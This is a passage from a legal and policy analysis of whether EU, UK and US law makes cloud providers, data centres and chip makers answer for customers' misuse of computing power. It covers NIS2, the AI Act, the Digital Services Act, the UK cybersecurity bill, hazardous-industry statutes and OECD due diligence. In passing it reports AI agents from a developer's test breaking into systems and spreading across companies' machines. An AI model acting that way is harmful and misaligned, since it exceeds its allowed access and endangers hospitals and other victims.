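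The Modal break-in is closer to what Article 21 covers, because outsiders took over a container on the provider's platform. If a similar break-in happened at a provider covered by NIS2, a regulator could ask why customers could publish access points that let anyone run code.

Companies must also consider the security of their "direct suppliers or service providers". A cloud provider therefore has to think about weaknesses in the chips and software it buys from Nvidia, but not about ASML's machines, which are several steps further up the chain. (A separate EU directive on supply-chain due diligence deals with human rights and environmental harm.)

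Article 21 contains no matching duty for cloud providers to examine their customers. The drafters did write a customer check into Article 28, which requires companies that register internet domain names to verify their customers' details.

The Commission's Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 sets more detailed rules for cloud providers, data centre operators and some other digital companies. They must keep a register of their direct suppliers, put security terms in supply contracts and monitor their systems for signs of an incident. The purpose of this monitoring is to protect the operator's own systems, though it might also reveal a customer's attack on someone else.

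Under Article 20, a company's management must approve its security measures, oversee them and take training. National law must make it possible to hold managers liable for the company's breaches. For the larger, "essential" companies, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the rest it must be at least €7 million or 1.4%. If an essential company ignores an order to fix its security, the authorities can seek to temporarily ban its chief executive from managing it.

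In January 2026 the Commission proposed amendments to NIS2 and a new Cybersecurity Act, which would let the EU restrict technology suppliers it considers high-risk because of their links to particular countries. It has also proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act. According to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*, that act aims to expand computing capacity in the EU and reduce dependence on foreign providers. These proposals are mainly about where Europe gets its technology, and neither of the act's aims would require a provider to examine its customers' work.

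### Which incidents must operators report?

NIS2 requires a company to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The Implementing Regulation specifies what counts as significant.

| Event | Cloud provider | Data centre operator |
|---|---|---|
| Complete outage | Report if longer than 30 minutes | Report, however short |
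| Reduced availability for more than an hour | Report if it affects over 5% of EU users or over 1 million of them, whichever is fewer | Report |
| Suspected malicious compromise of data connected with the service | Report | Report |
| Breach of physical access to the data centre | No specific rule | Report |

Both must also report an incident that causes them a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, or one that causes or could cause a death.

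Article 23 of the directive requires a company to report incidents that have a significant impact on the provision of its own services. The hospital would have to report the attack, but the cloud provider could argue that the reference to deaths did not apply to it because its service had run normally.

The scope of the rule on compromised data is harder to limit. If the rule covers everything that customers keep in the cloud, a provider might have to report every case in which an intruder used a stolen customer password to read a few files. Providers would prefer to report only failures in the security work they are responsible for. That narrower reading would exclude the Modal break-in, if Modal's account of it is correct. The wider reading would give regulators an earlier warning of AI agents moving from one customer's machines to another's, but they would have to find it among many minor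 reports.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers of digital products, including chip makers, to report severe security incidents and any flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. Their first two reports have the same deadlines of 24 and 72 hours. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that these duties apply to manufacturers outside the EU that sell there, but generally not to standalone cloud services.

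The act's main product requirements apply from December 2027. One is that a product must do as little harm as possible to the availability of other devices and networks. A chip maker would therefore have to consider the risk that hackers could hijack its hardware and use it in an attack, but not what an owner might do with a secure chip.

### Critical entities and suppliers to banks

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive, also from 2022, deals with threats such as sabotage, terrorism and natural disasters. Member states identify the companies that essential services depend on, and those companies must assess the risks and prepare for them. The companies identified can include cloud and data centre operators, but Article 8 exempts digital infrastructure from the directive's main duties because NIS2 already covers those operators' physical security.

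The directive still affects them indirectly. If a state identifies a data centre operator as critical, NIS2 treats it as an essential company whatever its size. A hospital that a state has identified as critical must assess how much it depends on other essential services, which could include its cloud provider. The hospital would then have to plan for an outage, but nobody would have to assess whether the provider's other customers might attack the hospital.

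The EU has stricter rules for the financial sector. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial companies to manage the risks from their technology suppliers. It also puts the most important suppliers under direct EU oversight. In November 2025 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities published the first list of 19 such suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM, and the data centre companies Equinix and InterXion.

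A supplier is on this list because many financial companies depend on it and would struggle to replace it. Supervisors can demand documents, inspect its premises and recommend changes. They examine how it manages "the ICT [information and communication technology] risk which it may pose to financial entities", meaning risks to its service as they affect customers such as banks.

DORA shows that regulators can supervise a cloud company directly, but its penalties for suppliers are modest. If a supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, supervisors can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months, which totals at most about half a percent of a year's turnover. A supplier may also reject a recommendation if it explains why. National authorities can then, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service. This power gives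 supervisors considerable influence over Amazon or Microsoft in theory, though banks could find leaving very disruptive.

### Suppliers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts most duties on the "provider", the company that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that decides which emergency patients to treat first, to have a written agreement with any company that supplies "tools, services, components, or processes" used in the system.

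If a company ran such a system on rented machines, its agreement with the cloud provider would have to set out the information, technical access and other help the company needed to comply with the Act. This might include activity logs and details of how the provider protects the machines. The provider would help its customer assess the system's risks but would not have to make its own assessment.

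It is unclear whether renting out plain computing power counts as supplying a service used in the system. The Act's introductory text mentions suppliers that contribute to training a model, which supports a broad reading. A cloud provider could object that this reading might also require an agreement with the electricity company. The question is not yet urgent, because the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

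Article 55 comes much closer to a duty to prevent catastrophe. It applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one. On Heim and colleagues' assumptions, about 6,000 H100s could perform that many operations in 90 days.

The provider of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use. It must report serious incidents and secure both the model and its "physical infrastructure". The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

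These duties apply to a cloud company only if it counts as the provider of the model.

| What the cloud company does | Is it the model's provider? |
|---|---|
| Trains a model and sells it under its own name | Yes |
| Has another company build a model and sells it under its own name | Yes |
| Hosts a model that another developer offers under its own name | Generally no |
| Retrains another developer's model and offers the result | Yes, as a rule, if it used more than a third of the original training computation |
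| Rents out chips on which customers train their own models | No |

The one-third test comes from non-binding guidelines that the Commission published in 2025. Google has to assess what people might do with its own most advanced models, but not what customers might do with models they train on chips they rent from Google.

A developer that rents the machines holding its model must still secure them. As under California's SB 53, the cloud provider would have to help only if a contract required it.

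Lawyers could disagree about which incidents a developer must report. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious harm to property or the environment
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure

The July break-in at Hugging Face does not clearly fit any of them, so OpenAI could argue that it was not a serious incident. But the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide that OpenAI has signed, also calls on developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches connected with their models, normally within five days.

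OpenAI could also point out that a research prototype did most of the damage, since the Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. But the Commission's guidelines treat everything a company develops from one large training run as the same model, so the Act might still cover the prototype if it came from the same run as a model OpenAI sells.

### Can a law make hosts watch their customers?

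The EU's Digital Services Act, in force for all hosting companies since February 2024, limits any duty to monitor customers. Article 8 prohibits imposing a general obligation on hosts to monitor the information they store or "actively to seek facts or circumstances indicating illegal activity". The Act's introductory text gives cloud computing as an example of hosting.

In *Scarlet Extended v SABAM* (2011), the Court of Justice applied an earlier version of this monitoring ban when it rejected an order that would have made an internet provider filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music. The court also relied on the customers' right to data protection and the provider's freedom to run its business. A law that made cloud providers search every customer's code for bioweapons research would probably face the same objections. The EU could amend Article 8, but it could not override those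 fundamental rights in the same way.

The prohibition still allows narrower duties. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), the same court allowed national judges to order a host to remove copies of a particular defamatory post. A court could similarly order a provider to monitor one customer's account after a credible report about that account.

Customer checks also look compatible with Article 8, because they concern who the customer is, not what it stores. The Digital Services Act itself requires online marketplaces to collect and check the identity of their traders. Counting a customer's chip-hours should also be lawful, because the provider already has that information for billing. A duty to scan every customer's power and memory readings for signs of dangerous training would be more doubtful. Its defenders could argue that the provider would not be looking for illegal activity,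 because training a model is lawful, but that argument is weaker if the scan aims to catch criminals.

Under Article 18, a host must promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. For example, a cloud provider that received a credible report that its customer was attacking a hospital would have to tell the authorities. This duty concerns risk from use, and it applies to ordinary cloud hosts as well as companies that develop AI models.

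Hosts also lose some protection from liability for illegal material if they learn about it and do not quickly remove it or block access, so a provider might prefer not to look for it. Article 7 reduces this problem by allowing hosts to investigate in good faith without losing their protection for that reason alone. They must still report any evidence they find of a threat to life.

Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess systemic risks from the use of their services, including risks to public security. This duty does not generally cover cloud providers, because they store customers' material without making it public.

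### The British cybersecurity bill

British cloud providers already have to take proportionate security measures and report within 72 hours any incident that significantly affects their service. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* traces these duties to the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which implemented the EU directive that NIS2 later replaced. The regulations do not yet cover data centres as a separate category.

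The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would add them. It is still before Parliament. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords are due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* warns that many of the reforms will need further regulations before they take effect.

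The bill would extend the rules to three main groups of companies:

- **Data centre operators.** The rules would apply from a rated IT load of 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the operator uses the site only for its own needs, as Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* explains. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise them.
- **Managed service providers.** The definition given by techUK, the technology industry's trade group, requires both continuing management of a customer's IT and access to the customer's systems. A company that only rents out chips would not normally do this.
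- **Critical suppliers.** Regulators could designate a company whose failure would disrupt an essential or digital service badly enough to harm the economy or society.

The 1-megawatt threshold would cover sites about as small as those that can trigger the American remote-access rule. A chip maker is a less obvious candidate for designation as a critical supplier, because the chips it has delivered would keep working if its own computer systems failed.

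Companies would have to send a first report on an incident within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. They would also have to report some serious security breaches that had not yet disrupted the service. Cloud providers, managed service providers and data centre operators would have to warn customers likely to have been harmed by an incident. The maximum fine for serious breaches would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

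These duties mainly concern risks to the service. According to its official title, UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* concerns "the security and resilience of network and information systems". Baroness Ludford, a Liberal Democrat peer, tabled an amendment to add "risks arising from fraud" to the risks that digital providers must manage. It would have made providers consider one common way customers misuse their services. But UK Parliament's explanatory note for the amendment still presents fraud as a risk to the security of systems, so the bill's focus would have remained on protecting those systems.

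### Britain's AI amendments

The Hugging Face attack and similar incidents led the government to reconsider what the bill should do about AI. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to look at how companies could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the announcement contained no new power over AI developers, and told ITPro that the reporting duty might fall only on the victims, such as operators of essential services (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

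Her concern is valid because, if only the hospital had to report, investigators would learn of an attack but might not hear from the developer whose agents carried it out or the cloud provider whose machines the agents used.

On 19 October the UK government tabled an amendment on AI cyber incidents, with details to follow in later regulations, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith's (2026) opinion piece for UnHerd, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a government clause that would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require developers to test their models. Smith says the bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if a data centre or energy company used its model. The testing duty would then fall on the developer, and the data centre would not necessarily have to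 test anything itself.

Smith opposes the clause because Britain depends on foreign models and extra rules might delay access to them. She cites research finding that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. These figures fit her argument but don't show how many of the delays regulation caused.

Two parliamentarians proposed powers to intervene during an AI emergency. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would have created "last-resort" powers over data centres and AI models. The powers would have applied if an AI system in a data centre helped to compromise important computer systems. Unlike the rest of the bill, the amendment treated the data centre as a possible source of danger to others. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat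 peer, proposed a similar "kill switch".

The government rejected Clement-Jones's amendment, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop people misusing them abroad. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot also argues that a shutdown power would not have prevented this year's incidents, which he blames on poor configuration and monitoring. A shutdown could still limit the damage from an attack in progress. But a minister would have to know which data centre to shut down, and nobody traced the July attack to OpenAI's agents until a week after it had ended.

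The bill would also let ministers issue national-security directions. The government amendments in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) say these are for "particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests". If the clauses that grant the power are as broad as that description, a direction might one day require an operator to act against a dangerous customer. Each direction would respond to a known threat, so the power would not give operators a general duty to look for threats beforehand.

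Lord Holmes says that other government amendments would create a regime for high-risk vendors and could force companies to submit technology contracts for security clearance before signing them (Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*). Like the Commission's January proposal, these amendments concern companies' suppliers rather than their customers.

Government support for new data centres also comes with security conditions. Under the Data Centre Covenant, a policy published on 28 October 2026, operators of "strategic" sites can get help with grid connections if they meet five tests. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) lists stronger cybersecurity and sharing information with the government among the requirements. The Covenant is not legislation, and an operator that doesn't want the help can ignore its conditions. But the government could add a customer check without waiting for Parliament.

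In September 2026, Sobel introduced a separate private member's bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. It would ban AI systems capable of overriding human authorities in ways that seriously damage national security. It would also provide for monitoring and restricting "precursors", the resources that someone could use to develop such a system (Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026)). Chips and rented computing power could plausibly count as precursors. Few private members' bills become law without the government's support.

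## Could safety duties from hazardous industries apply to computing infrastructure?

Laws on dangerous workplaces, chemical sites and nuclear plants make companies guard against disasters that would hurt the public, or pay for them afterwards. Section 3 of Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* is broad enough that a prosecutor could try to apply it to a cloud provider. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act on nuclear accidents and a clause of the Clean Air Act do not cover computing, but legislators could use them as models.

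### The Clean Air Act's general duty

In 1990 Congress added section 112(r)(1), the "General Duty Clause", to the Clean Air Act. It applies to owners and operators of fixed sites that produce, process, handle or store extremely hazardous substances. The EPA's *General Duty Clause Fact Sheet* (2020), from the US Environmental Protection Agency, sets out their three duties:

- identify the hazards of a release, using appropriate assessment techniques
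- design and maintain a safe facility, taking the steps necessary to prevent releases
- minimise the consequences of any accidental release that still happens

Any amount of an extremely hazardous substance triggers these duties. The EPA's *Which chemicals are covered by the general duty provisions?* explains that there is no fixed list of such substances.

Under separate rules, sites that hold listed chemicals above set quantities must follow a specified accident-prevention programme and file a risk management plan, most of which the public can read. A company that cuts its stocks below those quantities can stop filing the plan, but it still owes the general duty.

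The clause took effect without any further regulations, so companies have no official checklist. The EPA expects them to follow relevant industry codes, consider anything unusual about their own site and learn from accidents elsewhere in their industry. In one of the EPA's examples, a site had installed a water-based fire suppression system in areas that held water-reactive chemicals, and the clause required a system compatible with those chemicals.

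The EPA can act before an accident happens. In 2020 it could impose penalties of up to $48,192 for each day of a violation, a maximum that rises with inflation. According to the EPA's *General Duty Clause Enforcement Process and Authorities*, the agency can also seek an injunction, or it can order a company to remove an imminent and substantial danger.

The clause already applies to part of the AI supply chain, because chip factories use toxic gases such as arsine. A data centre that stored chlorine to treat its cooling water could also owe the duty. But in both cases the duty concerns the chemical. Computing power is not a substance, and a customer who uses rented machines to attack a hospital does not release any substance from the data centre. Even if the customer attacked a chemical plant and caused a leak there, the clause would apply to the plant's owner or operator, not to the cloud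 provider.

The clause is a model for duties to assess risk and take safeguards, but not for a duty to account for suppliers and customers. It requires a chemical maker to prevent releases from its own site, but not to find out what its buyers plan to do, so it would not have required the fertiliser companies to check whether buyers planned to make bombs.

### Britain's duty to the public

Section 3 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires every employer to conduct its business (its "undertaking") so that, "so far as is reasonably practicable", it does not expose people other than its employees to risks to their health or safety. The section names no particular industries or hazards. In 2007 a jury convicted London's Metropolitan Police of breaching it during an operation in which officers shot dead an innocent man.

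Breach is a crime, but the Act gives victims no right to sue for it. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone was injured. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), inspectors found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in the museum's cooling system. The museum argued that the prosecution had to prove actual danger to the public. The Court of Appeal held that "risk" means the possibility of danger, and said the museum's reading would cause "substantial emasculation" of a central part of the Act, according to XpertHR's *Risk involves no actual danger*.

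That ruling applies directly to data centres with similar cooling systems, so an operator that let the bacteria multiply could be guilty even if no passer-by fell ill.

In *R v EGS Ltd* (2009), the same court considered how much a prosecutor must prove. A nine-year-old boy had leaned through a gap beside an electric gate and pressed the exit button, and the opening gate crushed him. EGS had fitted the electrical parts. Its director said he had agreed the button's position with the main contractor, had no part in the later change that created the gap, and had not noticed the hazard. The trial judge thought the case against EGS too weak to put to a jury.

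The Court of Appeal disagreed. The prosecution had to prove only that EGS had exposed people to a risk that was more than trivial or fanciful, not that EGS had caused the death. EGS would then have to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable. Evidence that installers commonly put the button in that position was not enough to end the case.

A precaution is reasonably practicable unless its cost, time and trouble are grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. This standard is stricter than Learned Hand's test for negligence. If a safeguard costs £2 million a year and prevents £1.5 million of expected harm, a company could leave it out under Hand's test, but Section 3 would probably require it because the cost is only a third higher than the benefit.

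### Would section 3 cover a customer's attack?

In the hospital example, a prosecutor could argue that renting out machines is the provider's business and that this business exposed the patients to a risk. The prosecutor would not have to prove causation, which has held up the Ukrainian plaintiffs in Texas, because it is not part of the offence. The provider would then have to show that it could not reasonably have done more. That would be hard if it had ignored a credible report about the customer, because it could have closed the account at little cost.

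The strongest objection to applying section 3 is that the risk comes from the customer's conduct, not the provider's business. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, says that the risk must arise from the conduct of the company's own undertaking, and it regards control over both the working conditions and the place of work as very important. A cloud provider controls the building and the machines, but the customer decides what to run on them. If section 3 covered customers' crimes, a van-hire company could be guilty when a customer drove into a crowd, unless it proved that it had taken every reasonably practicable precaution. A court would be reluctant to read a criminal statute that broadly.

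The Law Gazette also reports a ruling that an "undertaking" includes cleaning, repairs and maintenance by independent contractors. A data centre operator therefore can't avoid section 3 by outsourcing the upkeep of its cooling system. But those contractors work for the operator, whereas a cloud customer acts for its own purposes.

The objection is weaker once the provider has received a credible warning, because keeping the machines running is then the provider's own decision.

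A provider might also argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. The court in *EGS* said that prosecutors need not prove that a risk was foreseeable. But in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a civil case about deafness, the Supreme Court held that foreseeability was relevant to whether something is unsafe. The In-House Lawyer's *The future is bright, the future is Tangerine* explains that the ruling raised new questions about section 3. The provider's argument would be weak if the attack resembled the Hugging Face break-in.

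HSE might not bring such a case, because it considers its own expertise and priorities, and a cyberattack is far from its usual work. It also generally leaves a risk to another regulator if that regulator's law deals with it fully, but Britain's cybersecurity rules do not fully cover this risk because they mainly concern risk to the service. The Act is also harder to apply if the provider's machines and staff are outside Great Britain.

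If section 3 did cover attacks by customers, companies would also have to assess the risk of those attacks, because the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 require employers to assess the risks that their business creates for people outside it.

### Chip makers and landlords under the 1974 Act

Section 6 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* separately requires companies that design, make, import or supply equipment for use at work to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that it is safe for workers to use. Designers and makers must also do any necessary research to discover and reduce "any risks to health or safety" that the equipment may create.

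On its own, that sentence could require a chip designer to study how an attacker might use its chips. But section 6 covers only matters within the company's control and excludes risks that nobody could reasonably foresee. A chip designer can control whether its hardware overheats but has little control over the software that customers run. The duty therefore fits faulty hardware much better than misuse.

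Two details could still help anyone drafting a law on chips. A British importer can be responsible for what a foreign designer or manufacturer did, so regulators have a company they can act against. A supplier can rely on a buyer's written promise to take specified safety steps, but only to a reasonable extent and only if those steps would make the equipment safe. This requirement is more demanding than the tick-box promises that the Ukrainian plaintiffs' lawyer criticised.

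Data centre landlords have duties under section 4, which covers anyone who controls premises where other companies' staff work. A landlord must take reasonable steps to keep the building and its equipment safe for a tenant's visiting engineers. The section protects people who use the premises, so it would not help patients in a distant hospital.

### Who pays for a nuclear accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 mainly covers compensation after a nuclear accident, while federal licensing rules cover prevention. The operator of a large reactor must buy the maximum private liability insurance available, currently about $500 million per site. If the damage exceeds that, the country's other reactor operators must contribute too, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The companies' liability is capped at the total of these two layers, around $16 billion. Kierans and colleagues point out that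 the cap does not limit the harm an accident can cause.

Under US law, victims of a nuclear accident can still sue a supplier, such as the maker of a faulty valve. But the operator's insurance and the industry's payments also cover the supplier, so it does not normally pay the victims itself. Congress wanted this protection partly because reactor makers were unwilling to risk financial ruin. British law goes further and generally makes only the operator liable.

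Under a similar law for AI, a developer's insurance might pay claims against Nvidia or Amazon. Victims could collect without working out which company in the supply chain was at fault, but infrastructure companies would have less financial reason to be careful. Legislators who created a pooled fund for AI firms would have to decide whether infrastructure companies should pay into it or be covered for free.

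Kierans and colleagues propose Price-Anderson as a model for companies that develop the most advanced AI. They want a federal body to certify developers' safety practices, and think a liability cap could persuade developers to adopt strict standards voluntarily. The nuclear precedent gives limited support for that idea. Reactor operators need a federal licence and insurance to run a plant, so their safety standards do not show what a cap would achieve by itself.

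They also note that nuclear operators with inadequate security remain liable for harm done by third parties, and infer that AI companies should be responsible when others misuse their systems. For infrastructure companies, this comparison works best when a thief steals a dangerous model from a cloud provider with weak security. It is much less convincing when a customer misuses machines the provider lawfully rented out, because no one has broken in.

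### How computing differs from chemicals and reactors

| | Clean Air Act general duty | Section 3 of the 1974 Act | Price-Anderson Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | Any amount of an extremely hazardous substance at a fixed site | Running a business that may expose outsiders to a health or safety risk | Operating a nuclear reactor |
| Is a risk assessment required? | Yes | Yes, under separate regulations | Not under the compensation rules; licensing deals with safety |
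| Must someone prove harm? | No | No | Yes, to get compensation |
| How does it treat suppliers? | They owe the duty only for their own sites | Section 6 gives them separate duties | They can be liable, but the operator's insurance and the industry's payments cover them |

The Clean Air Act's trigger would be hard to copy for computing. The Act's duty starts at any amount of a very toxic gas, which makes sense because even a small amount is dangerous whatever its owner intends. The same rule for computing power would cover every laptop, but a high threshold would miss an attacker who rents 50 chips. Legislators could instead borrow the Act's two levels, with a short general duty for all commercial cloud providers and a requirement that the largest publish a detailed plan.

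Hazards are also harder to measure in computing. Engineers can test how toxic a gas is, weigh the stock and estimate how far a leak would spread. Chip-hours do not measure danger, because someone could use the same number to train a translation model or to help design a weapon. Kierans and colleagues accept that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear compared with those of a reactor accident, but they think better catalogues of AI risks are making the nuclear industry's safety assessments easier to adapt.

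A chemical plant or reactor also occupies a fixed site, so its operator can plan for the people who live nearby, whereas an AI attack can run in several data centres at once and harm people in another country. "Minimise the consequences" is a clear instruction to a plant manager with a leaking tank, but a cloud provider can shut down only its own machines. The attack may continue on someone else's, as could have happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents were using computers at several companies.

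Even in the nuclear industry, a duty to assess risk can become a formality. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that the system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so safety problems persisted despite formal compliance. A law that required only a written assessment would probably not have made OpenAI stop its test after the June alarm, but one that also required companies to act on warnings might have.

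## Must company boards examine risks in their supply chains and customers' uses?

Under voluntary international guidelines, chip makers and cloud providers should find out whether their suppliers or customers are harming people. France and the EU have made parts of these guidelines binding, mainly those about suppliers. In the United States, company directors have a separate duty to oversee compliance with the law. They owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, not to people its customers might hurt.

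### Three ways to be involved in harm

The United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* in 2011. Under the principles, published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), companies should avoid causing or contributing to harm, and should try to prevent harm "directly linked" to their products or services through a business relationship, even if they did not contribute to it. Ruggie (2016), who led the drafting of the principles, stressed that causing harm, contributing to it and being linked to it each carry a different responsibility.

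| Involvement | Hospital example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | A cloud provider's staff carelessly shut down servers that run the hospital's equipment | Stop, and put the harm right |
| Contributing to it | The provider keeps renting machines to an attacker after a credible warning | Stop contributing, help to put the harm right and press the customer to stop |
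| Being directly linked to it | The attack runs on the provider's machines, but the provider had no warning | Use its influence over the customer to prevent or reduce the harm |

A company that is only linked to a harm can come to contribute to it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives the example of a developer that buys training images from a firm whose workers suffer from reviewing graphic material. The developer is at first only linked to the harm, but it may start contributing if it keeps buying and does nothing to address the problem.

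Whether a supplier has contributed to harm can also depend on who the customer is. In another OECD example, a company contributes to harm by selling worker-monitoring software to an employer with a record of illegal union-busting. If a university gets the same software for a study and secretly uses it on its own staff, the seller has not contributed, because nothing suggested that the university would do this. This reasoning resembles negligent entrustment, which also depends on what the supplier had reason to know about the customer.

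### What the OECD asks of companies that supply compute

The OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises turn these principles into steps for companies. The OECD revised them in 2023 to make clear that companies should look at their customers as well as their suppliers. *Updated OECD Guidelines reconfirm downstream application of due diligence* notes that this includes looking at foreseeable misuse. Individual consumers do not generally count as business relationships, according to the International Bar Association's *Updated OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises*, though a company can still contribute to harm they cause.

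The OECD later applied these steps to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. It names compute providers, cloud providers, and chip makers and distributors among the companies that should carry them out. A cloud provider should identify which customers are developing AI and form a first impression of what they are building. If a customer looks high-risk, the OECD suggests that the provider ask it:

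- what serious risks it has found, and how it decided which to deal with first
- what it has done about them, and when it will finish
- how it checks that its safeguards work
- whether it helps to put right any harm

If the customer will not answer, the provider can turn to outside assessments, such as academic studies, and keep asking. These questions go further than the American remote-access rule, which is about where customers are based and who owns them. The provider would learn something about the model itself from the answers, although it would still be relying largely on the customer's word.

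The guidance covers catastrophic risk in two ways. Its list of potentially high-risk uses includes those that make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons easier to develop. It also tells companies to judge severity by how grave the harm would be, how many people it would affect and whether it could be undone. A company that faces both a common minor harm and an unlikely but very severe one should monitor both. But the OECD did not say which AI risks matter most, so a cloud provider could follow every step while concentrating on privacy and discrimination and hardly considering bioweapons. The campaign network OECD Watch, in *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI*, called this lack of ranking a serious gap.

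When a provider finds a problem, the OECD wants it to use its influence first and end the relationship only as a last resort. The provider can write conditions into contracts, make future orders depend on improvement, or restrict updates, customer support and the servers an AI system needs to run. If the harm is severe enough, it may end the relationship at once.

The OECD also calls companies "control points" when a few of them deal with a large part of the industry, and gives chip makers as an example. Other companies can save effort by checking whether a control point does its own due diligence. In practice, a start-up that depends on Nvidia's chips has little power to demand due diligence from Nvidia, which has much more power over the start-up.

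Anyone can complain about a company to a National Contact Point, an office that each participating government runs to promote the guidelines. The office can mediate, publish its conclusions and make recommendations, but it cannot fine the company or order it to pay compensation.

### The French duty of vigilance

France made a version of these standards binding in 2017. Its law covers companies based in France that, counting their subsidiaries, have had at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide for two years running. This includes the telecoms group Orange but not Amazon's or Microsoft's parent company. OVHcloud, the largest French cloud provider, has about 3,000 employees, too few to be covered.

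A covered company must publish and carry out a "vigilance plan" to prevent serious harm to human rights, health, safety and the environment. The plan must include a map of the risks, regular checks on subsidiaries and suppliers, steps to reduce the risks, a way for people to report risks, and a way to monitor results.

Anyone with a legitimate interest can send the company a formal notice and, if it has not complied after three months, ask a court to order compliance. In 2023 a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to produce a more precise risk map after a trade union sued over working conditions at subcontractors. A cloud company whose plan addressed misuse in one vague sentence would risk a similar order, if the law covers misuse at all.

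Victims can claim compensation, but they must prove that a failure in the company's vigilance caused their injury. The law imposes no fines because France's Constitutional Council struck them out before it took effect.

The law mentions subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers, but not customers. However, it also covers harm from the company's own activities, and a victim could argue that these include renting machines to an attacker. Campaigners made a comparable argument in 2023 when they sued the bank BNP Paribas over its financing of fossil fuel companies. The argument is easier to make against a bank, because critics can point to known borrowers with published plans, than against a provider that barely knew the customer who caused the harm.

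### The EU directive after the 2026 cuts

The EU adopted its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in 2024 and cut it back heavily in Directive 2026/470, which took effect on 18 March 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*, the cuts were meant to make the EU more competitive.

| | Directive as adopted in 2024 | Directive as amended in 2026 |
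|---|---|---|
| EU companies | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million worldwide turnover | 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion worldwide turnover |
| Companies from outside the EU | Over €450 million turnover in the EU | €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
| When companies must comply | In stages from July 2027 | July 2029 |
| Compensation for victims | A common EU rule on liability | Left to each country's law |

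DLA Piper's *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* gives the old thresholds, and its *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* gives the new ones. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and ASML are large enough to remain covered, but many specialist cloud companies are not.

Member states have until July 2028 to write the rules into national law. National regulators will then supervise companies, and the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover. The directive still requires full compensation where national law makes a company liable, but victims in different countries may have to prove different things.

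For catastrophic misuse, the definition of the "chain of activities" matters more than the thresholds. A company must examine its own operations, its subsidiaries and its suppliers. On the customer side, it must examine only businesses that distribute, transport or store its products on its behalf. The directive's introductory text adds that a company need not examine its business partners' activities downstream of its services. A cloud provider must therefore consider working conditions at the factory that built its servers, but not what its customers run on them.

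Chip makers get a further exemption, because the directive stops covering the distribution of products subject to EU export controls once a government has authorised their export. Legislators seem to have left those goods to export law, which, as applied to AI chips, barely addresses most dangerous uses.

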